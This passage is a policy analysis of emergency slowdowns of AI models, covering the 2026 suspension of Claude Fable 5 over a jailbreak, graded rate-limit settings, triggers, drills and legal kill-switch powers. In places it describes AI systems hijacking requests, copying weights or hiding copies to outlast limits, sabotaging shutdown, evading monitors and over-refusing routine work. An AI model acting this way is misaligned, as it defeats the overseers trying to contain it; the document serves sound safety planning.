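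Work displaced by the suspension may have strained Anthropic's other models. IsDown (2026) lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 from 10:03 p.m., four minutes after Willison's requests began to fail. This may be a coincidence, since IsDown also lists errors on at least one Claude model on each of the previous five days. But a provider that withdraws one model while recommending another should expect a surge in demand for the second.

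Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it disappeared. That is weak evidence of serious harm, because few hospitals would have depended on a three-day-old model. Customers could also switch to Opus 4.8 at once. The suspension affected Anthropic's remaining models so little that Microsoft made Claude generally available on Foundry while it was under way, on 29 June, as Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) noted. Withdrawing a model that customers had used for a year would be more disruptive.

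### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern. Officials gave their reasons afterwards, mostly through the press. One told Axios that no other model on the market reached the level set by Mythos, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government first. Nolan relayed a report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. The evidence for this was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion with it. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

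Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the suspension, said that the technique had uncovered a few simple vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic also complained that it had received only verbal evidence. By 30 June it had run its own tests, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and a rival's model, Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reached a similar view after Anthropic showed her the Amazon report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that a system's defenders normally ask.

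If Anthropic was right, the suspension did little to stop an attacker, who could have repeated the work on Opus 4.8, the model that Anthropic's error message recommended. The government worried that even a small flaw in Fable 5's safeguards might be a sign of a larger one, because those safeguards were all that separated the public from the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic accepts that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, and it said that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

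Nobody could have settled this argument on a Friday afternoon, and a partial cut looks attractive in such a case. Suppose a customer could send 500,000 new input tokens a minute to Fable 5, the limit for Anthropic's lowest standard class on the later Fable 5.2 in December. It could have sent 139 million tokens between the order's arrival at 5:21 p.m. and 9:59 p.m. If Anthropic had cut limits by 90 per cent when the order arrived and kept arguing, the customer could have sent about 14 million.

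Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, objected to the order on other grounds. He told Herrera and Nolan that criminals ignore export rules, and that he had recently used a less capable Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. The suspension also cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 for defence. Glasswing partners lost access for two weeks, or longer if they were outside the United States.

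Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. This seems the most serious long-term risk for anyone planning emergency measures. A company has less reason to hide a fault if it expects reporting it to lead to a few hours of reduced limits rather than a worldwide shutdown.

Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the suspension a "wake-up call" about relying on technology that another country can switch off.

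### The return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. Both models were still offline on the evening of 18 June.

The government first relaxed the order for selected organisations. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of named entities and their foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained restricted.

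The letter named organisations instead of nationalities, which gave Anthropic a rule it could follow. It also let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. The original order had barred them too, so some of the people best placed to test a repair presumably could not do so for two weeks.

Anthropic added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks forbidden requests. Anthropic says that it stops the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99 per cent of cases and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The finding on the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with the worldwide suspension, which their weakness had supposedly justified.

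The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. On 1 July, more than 18 days after cutting off access, Anthropic restored Fable 5 for users worldwide on its own platforms. It temporarily limited how much of their weekly allowance subscribers could use on the model.

Anthropic promised to restore the model on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible". AWS restored access almost at once. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found Fable 5 active in five Bedrock regions on 1 July, up from two on 10 June, although calls through Bedrock's newer endpoint failed. GitHub announced the same day that the model was available again in Copilot. *Fable's Return and Fallout* says only that access on the other hosts followed soon after.

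Some users complained that the restored model was worse than before the suspension because it refused basic biology questions and restricted ordinary coding work. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding tasks would go to Opus 4.8 and said it would refine the filter.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If the companies had agreed on such a scale before June, Anthropic and the government would at least have been arguing about the same questions.

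### How a slowdown would differ

Anthropic could not have complied with the export order by lowering rate limits, because supplying even one answer to a foreign user without a licence would have broken it. The suspension therefore did not test any of the mechanisms an emergency throttle would use, such as reduced token limits, exemptions for some accounts or a gradual return to full traffic.

The suspension also involved only one developer, whose other models kept running. Customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 or to rivals such as OpenAI, and nobody has published figures showing whether total AI use fell. A danger common to all leading models would require several companies to make similar cuts at once.

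Anthropic also had reasons to obey quickly, since it faced criminal penalties and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that doubted the order's legality, as Anthropic might have, could have kept the model running while it challenged the order in court.

Fable 5 did nothing to stay online. It ran on machines that Anthropic and its cloud hosts controlled, and it became unavailable when they stopped serving it. A model that had copied its weights to other machines could have kept running there after 9:59 p.m.

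## Designing a graded emergency setting

Staff who have to decide during an incident which limits to cut, for whom and by how much will lose time and make mistakes. A provider could instead prepare an emergency setting, which is a set of reduced limits that staff apply when an agreed trigger occurs. A graded setting has several levels, so staff can match the response to the danger.

### The 2023 proposal and what followed

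O'Brien and colleagues divide restrictions on a released model into five kinds:

- User restrictions block particular people or groups, or admit only approved ones.
- Access frequency limits cap the calls a model makes to other software, the prompts it accepts, the people who use it, or the applications that developers build on it.
- Capability restrictions weaken the model, for example by filtering its answers or shortening the text it can take into account.
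- Use restrictions prohibit high-stakes applications, or stop the model from browsing the web and operating other software.
- Shutdown withdraws the model.

The frequency limits do not cap tokens. A current version would need to, because a coding agent can hit its token limit after using 1 per cent of its request limit.

In one of the framework's invented scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts customers may send each hour. Agents that used to stall a few minutes into every hour become practical, and start-ups sell them to the public. Journalists then find that opposition groups are using agents to destabilise a small country's government. Another network of agents is stealing trade secrets about computer chips.

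The company's security team brings back an hourly prompt limit for everyone except vital customers it approved earlier, such as emergency services and energy companies that use the model for narrow purposes. It also contacts vital customers it had not approved and discusses moving them to other systems. The company identifies the culprits and lifts the limit several months later.

The decision might be harder than the scenario suggests. In the scenario, the company returns to a kind of limit that its customers had recently worked under, so it has some idea of what will break. But a 90 per cent cut would take most heavy customers well below anything they had planned for.

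Parts of the 2023 proposal have since appeared in company plans. The section on critical safety incidents in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers detection and triage, then investigation and mitigation, then reporting to outside bodies, which resembles the process O'Brien and colleagues recommended. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported in August that OpenAI considered its older Preparedness Framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

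OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it slowed the growth of its models that summer while it strengthened its safeguards. This slowed OpenAI's own development work, so it is weak evidence of how the company would treat customers' limits.

The closest official version of a graded setting is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which uses the phrase "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The bill lists milder measures, such as slowing a model's answers, restricting user access or reducing its computing power, and stronger ones, such as disabling a capability, suspending the model or shutting it down. It also lists moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in committee on 26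 November.

Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the bill as requiring developers to keep the ability to throttle their systems. The draft text would instead require large providers to be able to stop a model, end users' access, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the model down. It lists throttling only among the measures that the homeland security secretary must consider requiring, so unless the secretary added it, a provider could comply without being able to throttle.

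### Six settings

The table arranges existing controls into a ladder, from the least disruptive setting to the most.

| Setting | What it stops | Whom it hurts | How the provider undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze growth | Use above each customer's recent peak | New customers and companies launching products | Restore normal ramp limits |
| Hold batch jobs | Bulk work in the queue | Customers waiting for overnight results | Release the queue in portions and extend deadlines |
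| Cut pay-as-you-go limits by 90% | Heavy use of the API | Busy software companies and their clients | Raise limits in steps, vital services first |
| Cut subscribers' five-hour and weekly allowances | Long agent sessions in chat and coding products | Programmers, students and small firms | Restore the allowances and give everyone a free reset |
| Cut reserved capacity by half | Large groups of agents that ordinary limits miss | Companies that paid for a guarantee | Accept the refused requests again and settle any credits |
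| Admit approved customers only | All other use of the affected models | Almost everyone | Readmit customers in groups after checks |

A growth freeze causes so little disruption that staff could apply it while they were still deciding whether an alarm was real. At the same time, they should block upgrades to higher tiers, sales of reserved capacity, extra credits and saved resets. Otherwise customers could use these to get around each later cut.

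For subscriptions, a provider should reduce the allowance and keep the window the same length. Shortening a five-hour window to two hours without changing the allowance would let subscribers use more, because their allowance would reset more often.

Staff do not need to go through the settings in order. If the trouble came from agents in the provider's subscription coding product, cutting API limits first would restrict the wrong customers. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends asking where the incident comes from and what the least disruptive way to halt it would be, then who controls that mechanism and how to reach them. For a model on Amazon Bedrock, that would be AWS, so the prepared setting should include an AWS phone number.

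Withdrawing the model and shutdown go further than any step on the ladder. Cutting off a data centre's electricity from outside is a poor substitute for a provider's own controls. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that US officials could not lawfully cut the power quickly, and that on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when their grid connection failed.

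### A worked example

Suppose that 40 per cent of the computing a provider uses to serve customers goes to pay-as-you-go use, 20 per cent to reserved capacity, 10 per cent to batch jobs and 30 per cent to subscriptions. These shares are invented, and the example assumes that no customer moves work from one route to another. The fall in total load is then

fall in load = sum over all routes of share of load × cut in use on that route

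For pay-as-you-go customers, the example assumes a 76 per cent fall in use. This figure comes from applying a 90 per cent cut in limits to three invented customers. Use falls by less than the limits do because the customers were not using their full limits before the cut.

| Step | Load removed (% of original) | Load left (% of original) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold all batch jobs | 10 | 90 |
| Cut pay-as-you-go use by 76% | 40 × 0.76 = 30.4 | 59.6 |
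| Halve subscription use | 30 × 0.5 = 15 | 44.6 |
| Halve reserved use | 20 × 0.5 = 10 | 34.6 |

The first three steps remove about 55 per cent of the load. Reserved capacity would then make up 45 per cent of the remaining load, up from 20 per cent at the start. Halving reserved use brings the total reduction to about 65 per cent. To remove 80 per cent, the provider would also have to stop subscriptions completely.

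The subscription and reserved figures are cuts in use. Because customers don't use everything they are allotted, the provider would have to cut allowances and reservations by more than half to achieve those reductions.

If customers sent a fifth of the blocked work through other routes, the fall would be 44 per cent instead of 55. Keeping full service for approved customers would reduce the fall less, to about 52 per cent if they accounted for a tenth of pay-as-you-go use.

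The developer's own research, which by Epoch AI's estimate took most of OpenAI's computing spending in 2024, is outside this calculation.

### The approved list

Before an emergency, a provider should list the customers who will keep their service, because staff cannot judge thousands of claims in an afternoon. Approving particular jobs would be better than approving whole organisations. A hospital group could register the project that runs triage but not the one that writes its newsletter. The provider could then set the approved project's limit slightly above its normal peak, so that someone who stole its credentials could not run a thousand agents on it.

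Every customer has a reason to claim that its work is vital, and an AI company is badly placed to judge whether a clinic could manage without its triage software. A health regulator could judge that, while the provider checked who controlled the account and how well they protected it. Software companies that serve hospitals would have to put those clients in separate projects. Applications should be free, or the list of approved accounts would favour large customers, as usage tiers and reservations do. An outside auditor could check a sample of the list each year.

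Attackers would have a strong reason to take over approved accounts. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, criminals use a leaked model to get round the safeguards on a more capable one. The company considers letting approved customers and safety testers keep access, but concludes that the leaked model could help attackers break into those accounts, so it withdraws its own model from everyone. A provider therefore needs to be able to suspend approved accounts too.

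Approval also does not help a customer if the model itself is faulty. In a third scenario, a model hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power. Approved customers keep their access, but about 15 per cent of their requests get answers to someone else's question. Investigators notice that these stray answers all concern biology and work out that someone has tampered with the requests.

Approved customers would still need a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require fallback plans. They also want uptime commitments to make exceptions for emergencies, so that a company does not feel pressure to restore a dangerous model.

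### Automatic and human triggers

In the hijacking scenario, an automatic rule restricts the service to approved customers when users mark more than 3 per cent of answers as unsatisfactory. Such a rule may trigger late. Between 1 a.m. and 2 a.m., about 15 per cent of answers are wrong, but people see only a tenth of those because software handles the rest. If people marked every wrong answer they saw and nothing else, the rate would be 1.5 per cent. It would reach 3 per cent only when 30 per cent of all answers were wrong, about an hour later.

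A 1 per cent threshold would have caught the fault during the first hour, but it would also cause more false alarms. An attacker might trigger it on purpose by using many accounts to mark good answers as bad, cutting off everyone else.

For accidents, such as groups of agents interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends automatic circuit-breakers that reset quickly, because breaking the connection between the agents stops the trouble. For an AI system that is deliberately resisting control, the paper recommends measures that people authorise and increase step by step, because an intelligent opponent will adapt to them.

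A provider could follow this by letting software freeze growth, hold batch jobs and cut pay-as-you-go limits for perhaps an hour, while a person on duty confirms the cut or lets it lapse. The approved-only setting and cuts to reserved capacity would need a human decision from the start, since they do the most harm if the alarm is false.

Whoever can trigger the emergency setting must be able to act at night. In a scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, the chief executive and the head of security are asleep at 5 a.m., so the leader of the security team consults the company's written plan and shuts the model down without waiting for them. O'Brien and colleagues also mention the cord that any worker on Toyota's production lines can pull to stop work. A provider could similarly let many people tighten limits but require senior approval to loosen them.

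The triggers need to be specific enough for staff to apply under pressure. Some triggers in the AI Kill Switch Act would come too late for a throttle, such as unintended model behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Staff would need triggers based on warning signs, such as a sudden rise in similar requests from newly opened accounts.

### Practice

Freedom Bunker's *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026) relays an Axios report from October that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI firms were privately working through scenarios in which a major incident provokes public anger and demands for a shutdown. OpenAI told Axios that its exercises covered a range of possibilities. Such discussions can settle who makes decisions in an emergency, but they cannot show whether a reduced rate limit works.

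A live drill would test that. A provider could offer some customers credits to let it cut their limits by 90 per cent for an hour, without telling them which hour. Staff would record how long the change took to spread, how far use fell and how long customers took to recover. If use fell by only 40 per cent instead of the expected 76, staff would know to look for a route they had missed, such as fast mode or a cloud host. The hospital group would find out whether its software sent triage requests first.

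Drills should also check what agents do after a cut. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then confirms that it has stopped all activity and lost access to other systems. The article recommends testing agents in teams, because about 700 OpenAI agents acted together in the July attack on Hugging Face, although testers had meant them to work separately. The equivalent for a throttle would be to check whether scripts the agents started before the cut are still running.

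### Lifting the cut

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that relaxing containment before removing the threat puts everyone back where they started. A provider could make this mistake by restoring full service as soon as the danger seems to fade. For example, an AI system that had hidden copies of itself on other machines could wait for the limits to rise.

An automatic expiry time is safe for some cuts and dangerous for others. If two companies' agents had been sending each other endless requests, an hour's cut followed by an automatic reset might be enough. If a criminal group was behind the incident, it could wait out the hour, so staff would have to extend the cut until someone senior ended it.

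When staff lift a cut, they could restore customers to a quarter of their normal limits, then half, then all, checking for the original problem at each stage. If the model caused the problem, O'Brien and colleagues recommend testing it extensively before its return, ideally with outside experts, and holding it to a much higher standard if it is capable of causing a catastrophe.

### False alarms

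Serious incidents are rare, so most alarms will be false even if the detector is good. Suppose an incident begins on one day in a thousand, and a detector catches 95 per cent of real incidents but also goes off by mistake on 1 per cent of ordinary days. The provider would get about four alarms a year, and only about one in twelve would be real.

In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says that a switch could itself cause uncertainty and economic harm if used too aggressively or without clear standards. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, which deals with state governors, argues that an AI company's internal warning should not justify emergency powers unless someone independent has examined it.

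These are good arguments against going straight to a shutdown, but they are weaker against the mildest settings. Four unnecessary one-hour growth freezes a year would do little harm. O'Brien and colleagues similarly recommend a low threshold for gentle responses and a high one for severe responses. A provider could also publish its number of false alarms, so customers could see whether the thresholds needed changing.

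Repeated false alarms would still do harm, because staff start to ignore them and customers may move to a rival that never throttles anyone. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI companies could reduce the financial pressure by pooling their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. The members would need rules to stop a company from claiming for an ordinary shortage of capacity.

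### Defenders and dependent services

An emergency cut to rate limits slows the people trying to stop an attack as well as the attackers. A security team might need to read millions of lines of server records within hours, and a throttle restricts that kind of heavy use. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender" after OpenAI's agents broke into the company.

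Security teams at hospitals, banks and power companies should be able to join the approved list and get a higher limit for use only during an incident. The organisations that Anthropic has verified for Claude Mythos would be a reasonable starting point, though any small security firm left off the list would still be throttled. The higher limit would be very valuable to an attacker, so these accounts would need the strictest login checks, and the provider should monitor their use during the throttling.

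Other dependent customers are harder to protect. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told ITPro that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few leading models, while large ones can afford to use a wide range. A throttle harms smaller companies less than a shutdown, but a small software company that ran close to its limit and had no second provider might have to turn away its own customers while the cut lasted.

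Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that a mandatory switch could create "a false baseline of safety", with companies doing what the rule requires and no more. A voluntary setting could also create a false sense of safety if a company released a riskier model because it was confident that it could slow the model down later. A tested throttle should not be a reason to relax the checks before release.

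### Danger that needs few tokens

A single agent can do serious damage while using few tokens. An agent that sends a request with 2,500 new input tokens every 30 seconds uses 5,000 a minute. If a provider cut a limit of 2,000,000 input tokens a minute by 90 per cent, the customer could still run 40 of these agents at full speed. To slow a lone agent to half speed, the provider would have to cut the limit by more than 99.8 per cent.

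Tokens per minute also don't measure how long an agent has been working. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access to one such model after limited internal use revealed kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. If an agent is likely to do something harmful at its 500th step, slowing it by 90 per cent only delays that step, unless someone uses the extra time to stop it.

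Limits on run length and tools would fit these cases better. A provider could require a person to approve an agent's work after every 100 steps, or refuse requests that let the model operate other software. Refusing tool use would stop most agents at once without affecting the hospital's letter-writing program, which only needs text back. It would also break a triage system that looked up test results through a tool, so the provider would have to exempt that system.

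Customers could evade both limits. Unless a provider runs the agent itself, it sees a series of separate requests, so a customer could end a long run, have the model summarise its progress and start again. A customer could also ask the model to write commands as ordinary text, then have their own script carry them out. These limits would work much better against a faulty model used by ordinary customers than against a determined criminal.

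A single dangerous answer, such as instructions for making a pathogen, still calls for an output filter or withdrawal of the model. If staff cannot tell at first which kind of danger they face, they should suspend the suspicious accounts and throttle everyone else while they find out.

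## Who could order a slowdown across several providers

A provider's emergency setting slows only its own customers, and many of them can send their work to a rival. A slowdown's effect therefore depends on how many providers join it and whether anyone can require them to.

### How work moves to a rival

Many companies route their requests through a gateway that holds a ranked list of models. If the first model returns an error or doesn't answer in time, the gateway reformats the request for the second provider and sends it there, which is called failover. After several failures in a row, the gateway may skip the first provider for some minutes before testing it again. A doctor whose hospital uses such a gateway might notice only that a discharge letter took two seconds longer and read a little differently.

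An emergency cut that returned ordinary 429 errors would automatically trigger failover to other providers. A long wait in the Retry-After header would delay a simple program but make a gateway more likely to switch providers.

Heavy users cannot move all their work to another provider at once, though, because they need an account there and its limits apply. A company that sends 10,000,000 tokens a minute to Claude might have a little-used account in OpenAI's Launch tier, which allowed 4,000,000 on GPT-6 Astra in November 2026. If it followed OpenAI's advice on growth, it could send 1,000,000 tokens a minute immediately and increase that by 50% every 15 minutes. It would take about 51 minutes to reach 4,000,000, and it could not move the other 6,000,000 there. Other providers would have most of an hour to join the slowdown before this customer had moved what it could. A criminal group that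 already had busy accounts with every provider would not face this delay.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 gives little idea of how much work moves to other providers. The errors that followed on Claude Opus 4.8 may mean that customers switched to that model, also from Anthropic, but nobody has published figures for how much work went to OpenAI or Google.

A simple model shows why the number of participants matters so much. Imagine three large providers with 30 per cent of all use each, and several small ones that share the other 10 per cent. Each participant cuts its use by 76 per cent, as in the earlier example of a 90 per cent cut in limits. All the blocked work tries to move, and each provider outside the scheme has enough spare chips to take on an extra fifth of its normal use. Then

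fall in total use = work blocked − the smaller of (work blocked, spare capacity outside the scheme)

| Large providers taking part | Work blocked (% of all use) | Spare capacity outside | Fall in total use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 22.8 | 14 | 8.8 |
| Two | 45.6 | 8 | 37.6 |
| Three | 68.4 | 2 | 66.4 |

Adding the second provider more than quadruples the effect, because it blocks its own customers and also stops taking customers from the first. The figures are invented, and real customers would not all try to move. But a provider that acts alone while its rivals have idle chips could lose much of its business and barely reduce the danger.

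In their essay *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, say that pausing work on the company's most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". They complain of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Cutting off paying customers would cost OpenAI more, and sooner, than that pause in internal work did.

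### Powers that exist now

Governments already have some powers over several providers at once, but nobody designed them for slowing down customers' use.

| | Whom it binds | Trigger | Likely speed | Can it require a partial cut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Any company that receives a letter | Officials decide that a supply needs a licence | Hours | Indirectly, through the terms of a licence |
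| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | A breach, or serious concern about systemic risk after an evaluation | Probably weeks | Probably |
| Chinese law | Providers and networks in China | Unlawful use, or a grave threat to public order | Possibly hours | Yes, for particular users or areas |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | None | None | No |

#### US export controls

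The June order against Anthropic shows that the Commerce Department can act within a day. Each "is informed" letter binds one company, but the department can send several. In May 2025 Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the leading suppliers of chip-design software, all reported that the department had restricted their sales to China through such letters.

A licence requirement bars a company from supplying a product until the department grants a licence. Since licences can carry conditions, officials could in principle license each AI company to serve foreigners up to, say, a tenth of last month's volume. They would have to write that licence in advance and issue it with the letter, or the companies would have to stop serving foreigners entirely until it arrived. The controls also don't cover Americans at home, so a gang in Ohio could keep its full usage unless the company cut off everyone because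 it could not tell its users apart, as Anthropic did in June. The legal doubts about treating access to a hosted model as an export would also remain.

#### The European Commission

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents and evaluate a model. It can also ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

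A cut in rate limits would seem to count as a restriction, or as a measure to reduce risk. Of the powers here, this one comes nearest to a legal basis for a partial slowdown by every major provider, since it binds American and Chinese companies that sell in the EU as well as European ones. However, the Commission has to deal with one provider at a time. It can order risk reduction only after an evaluation has given it serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, and it may open a dialogue with the provider before requesting any measures. The procedure is therefore better suited to a fault that officials have studied for weeks than to a sudden attack.

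Some warnings should arrive quickly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares reporting rules around the world. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, gives providers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Even two days is a long time during an attack by AI agents.

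#### China

China handles all emergencies in four phases: preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response and rebuilding. According to Zhang and colleagues, the national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, the standards committee TC260 issued a guide that applies the four phases to generative AI services and sorts incidents into four levels of severity. The guide is advisory, and Zhang and colleagues judge that China's preparations for an AI catastrophe remain underdeveloped.

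The binding powers are in older laws. China's 2023 rules on generative AI oblige providers to warn users who break the law, restrict their functions, or suspend or end their service, but these measures apply to one user at a time. The Cybersecurity Law, as China passed it in 2016, also allows temporary limits on network communications in a particular area when the State Council, the country's cabinet, approves them to deal with a major threat to public order. Such limits would affect every AI provider in the area at once, but also unrelated services such as hospital email.

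#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, so it cannot require a partial cut or a stop. Its auditors could still help in a slowdown by checking whether a company had done what it promised.

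State laws in the US add reporting duties. Zhang and colleagues write that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours, and that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. A governor might learn of a problem through these transparency laws but could not use them to order a slowdown.

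### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, goes further than any other bill towards a federal power to slow AI. According to House records, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and his co-sponsor is Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January.

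Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft of 13 July, the homeland security secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would require action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which "may include" stopping the model, ending users' access, suspending particular accounts or shutting the system down. Throttling is not among those examples, but "may" seems to leave room for it, and a proportionate response to a moderate danger would often be partial. The sponsors read it that way, and Congressman Ted Lieu described the bill as letting the secretary order "a slow down or shutdown". Naming throttling in the emergency clause would be safer than leaving a company's lawyers to argue about it during an incident.

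Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the developer would carry out the order itself, and officials would get no direct access to its servers. The developer would have to act "as soon as practicable", with no deadline in hours. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell affected users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check by audit, inspection or data from the developer's systems.

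A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. A company that doubted the order's legality would have to obey it first, which would remove one obstacle to a fast cut.

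The draft sets a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. That would ruin the smallest company covered, which might earn about $1.4 million a day from its model. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year earns about $137 million a day, so the maximum fine would be about 15 per cent of its revenue. The larger company would probably still obey, if only because the attorney general could take it to court.

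The draft would make it hard to slow several providers at once, because the secretary could act against "the covered entity at issue" only after finding that a covered incident had occurred. An incident at OpenAI would justify an order only to OpenAI, whose customers could move to Anthropic or Google the same day. To slow all three, the secretary would need to find an incident at each, or argue that one incident involved them all.

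The definition of an incident also fits some dangers badly. It covers a model that sabotages a shutdown, hides its actions from monitors, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It might not cover an attack in which criminals direct an obedient model against a power company, since the model would be doing what its operator wanted. The draft also excludes structured testing. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the draft would cover a case like the attack on Hugging Face, which began in one of OpenAI's internal tests with an unreleased model.

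Finally, the draft covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and only companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A cloud host such as AWS could qualify for the models it sells, which would help an order reach Claude on Bedrock. Smaller providers, and those whose models cost less to develop, would be exempt, so blocked work would probably move to them. The secretary could update these definitions by rule each year, but not within hours during an emergency.

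### California and the companies' own plans

In California, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to prepare recommendations on the most powerful AI systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both sent proposals, which the Russian technology site iXBT compared in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* ("Anthropic and OpenAI proposed different ways to stop dangerous AI").

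Anthropic's paper of 15 October proposed a "circuit breaker" that could contain a problem at the level of a single agent, customer, deployment or model. If an independent check confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm, the state's attorney general could ask a court to suspend the model temporarily. The suspension could cover customer use, the company's internal use and further development.

In its letter of 20 October, OpenAI preferred the term "emergency shutdown mechanisms" because no single button works for every system. Depending on the case, a company might stop a training run, isolate an agent, take away its tools or network access, or pause the service. OpenAI would require developers to build and use these mechanisms. It would also divide the duties among developers, computing suppliers and the businesses that deploy models, according to what each one controls.

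OpenAI's division of duties would suit a slowdown better, since on Bedrock only AWS can lower a customer's limit. Anthropic's proposal has the advantage that an outside authority can act when the company will not, but a court would need evidence and a hearing, and an emergency judge might take a day or more to rule. According to iXBT, both companies concentrate on isolating or suspending systems. Neither proposes a percentage cut for all customers or says what rivals should do while one company's model is offline.

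A panel of four experts reported to Newsom on 18 November. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says that the panel's proposals would let state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut those systems down, and the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

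As reported, this is a power to stop a system when a single company refuses to act. A state that could only shut a model down might hesitate while the facts were unclear. The demonstrations would be more useful if a company also had to show that it could cut use by half and then restore it.

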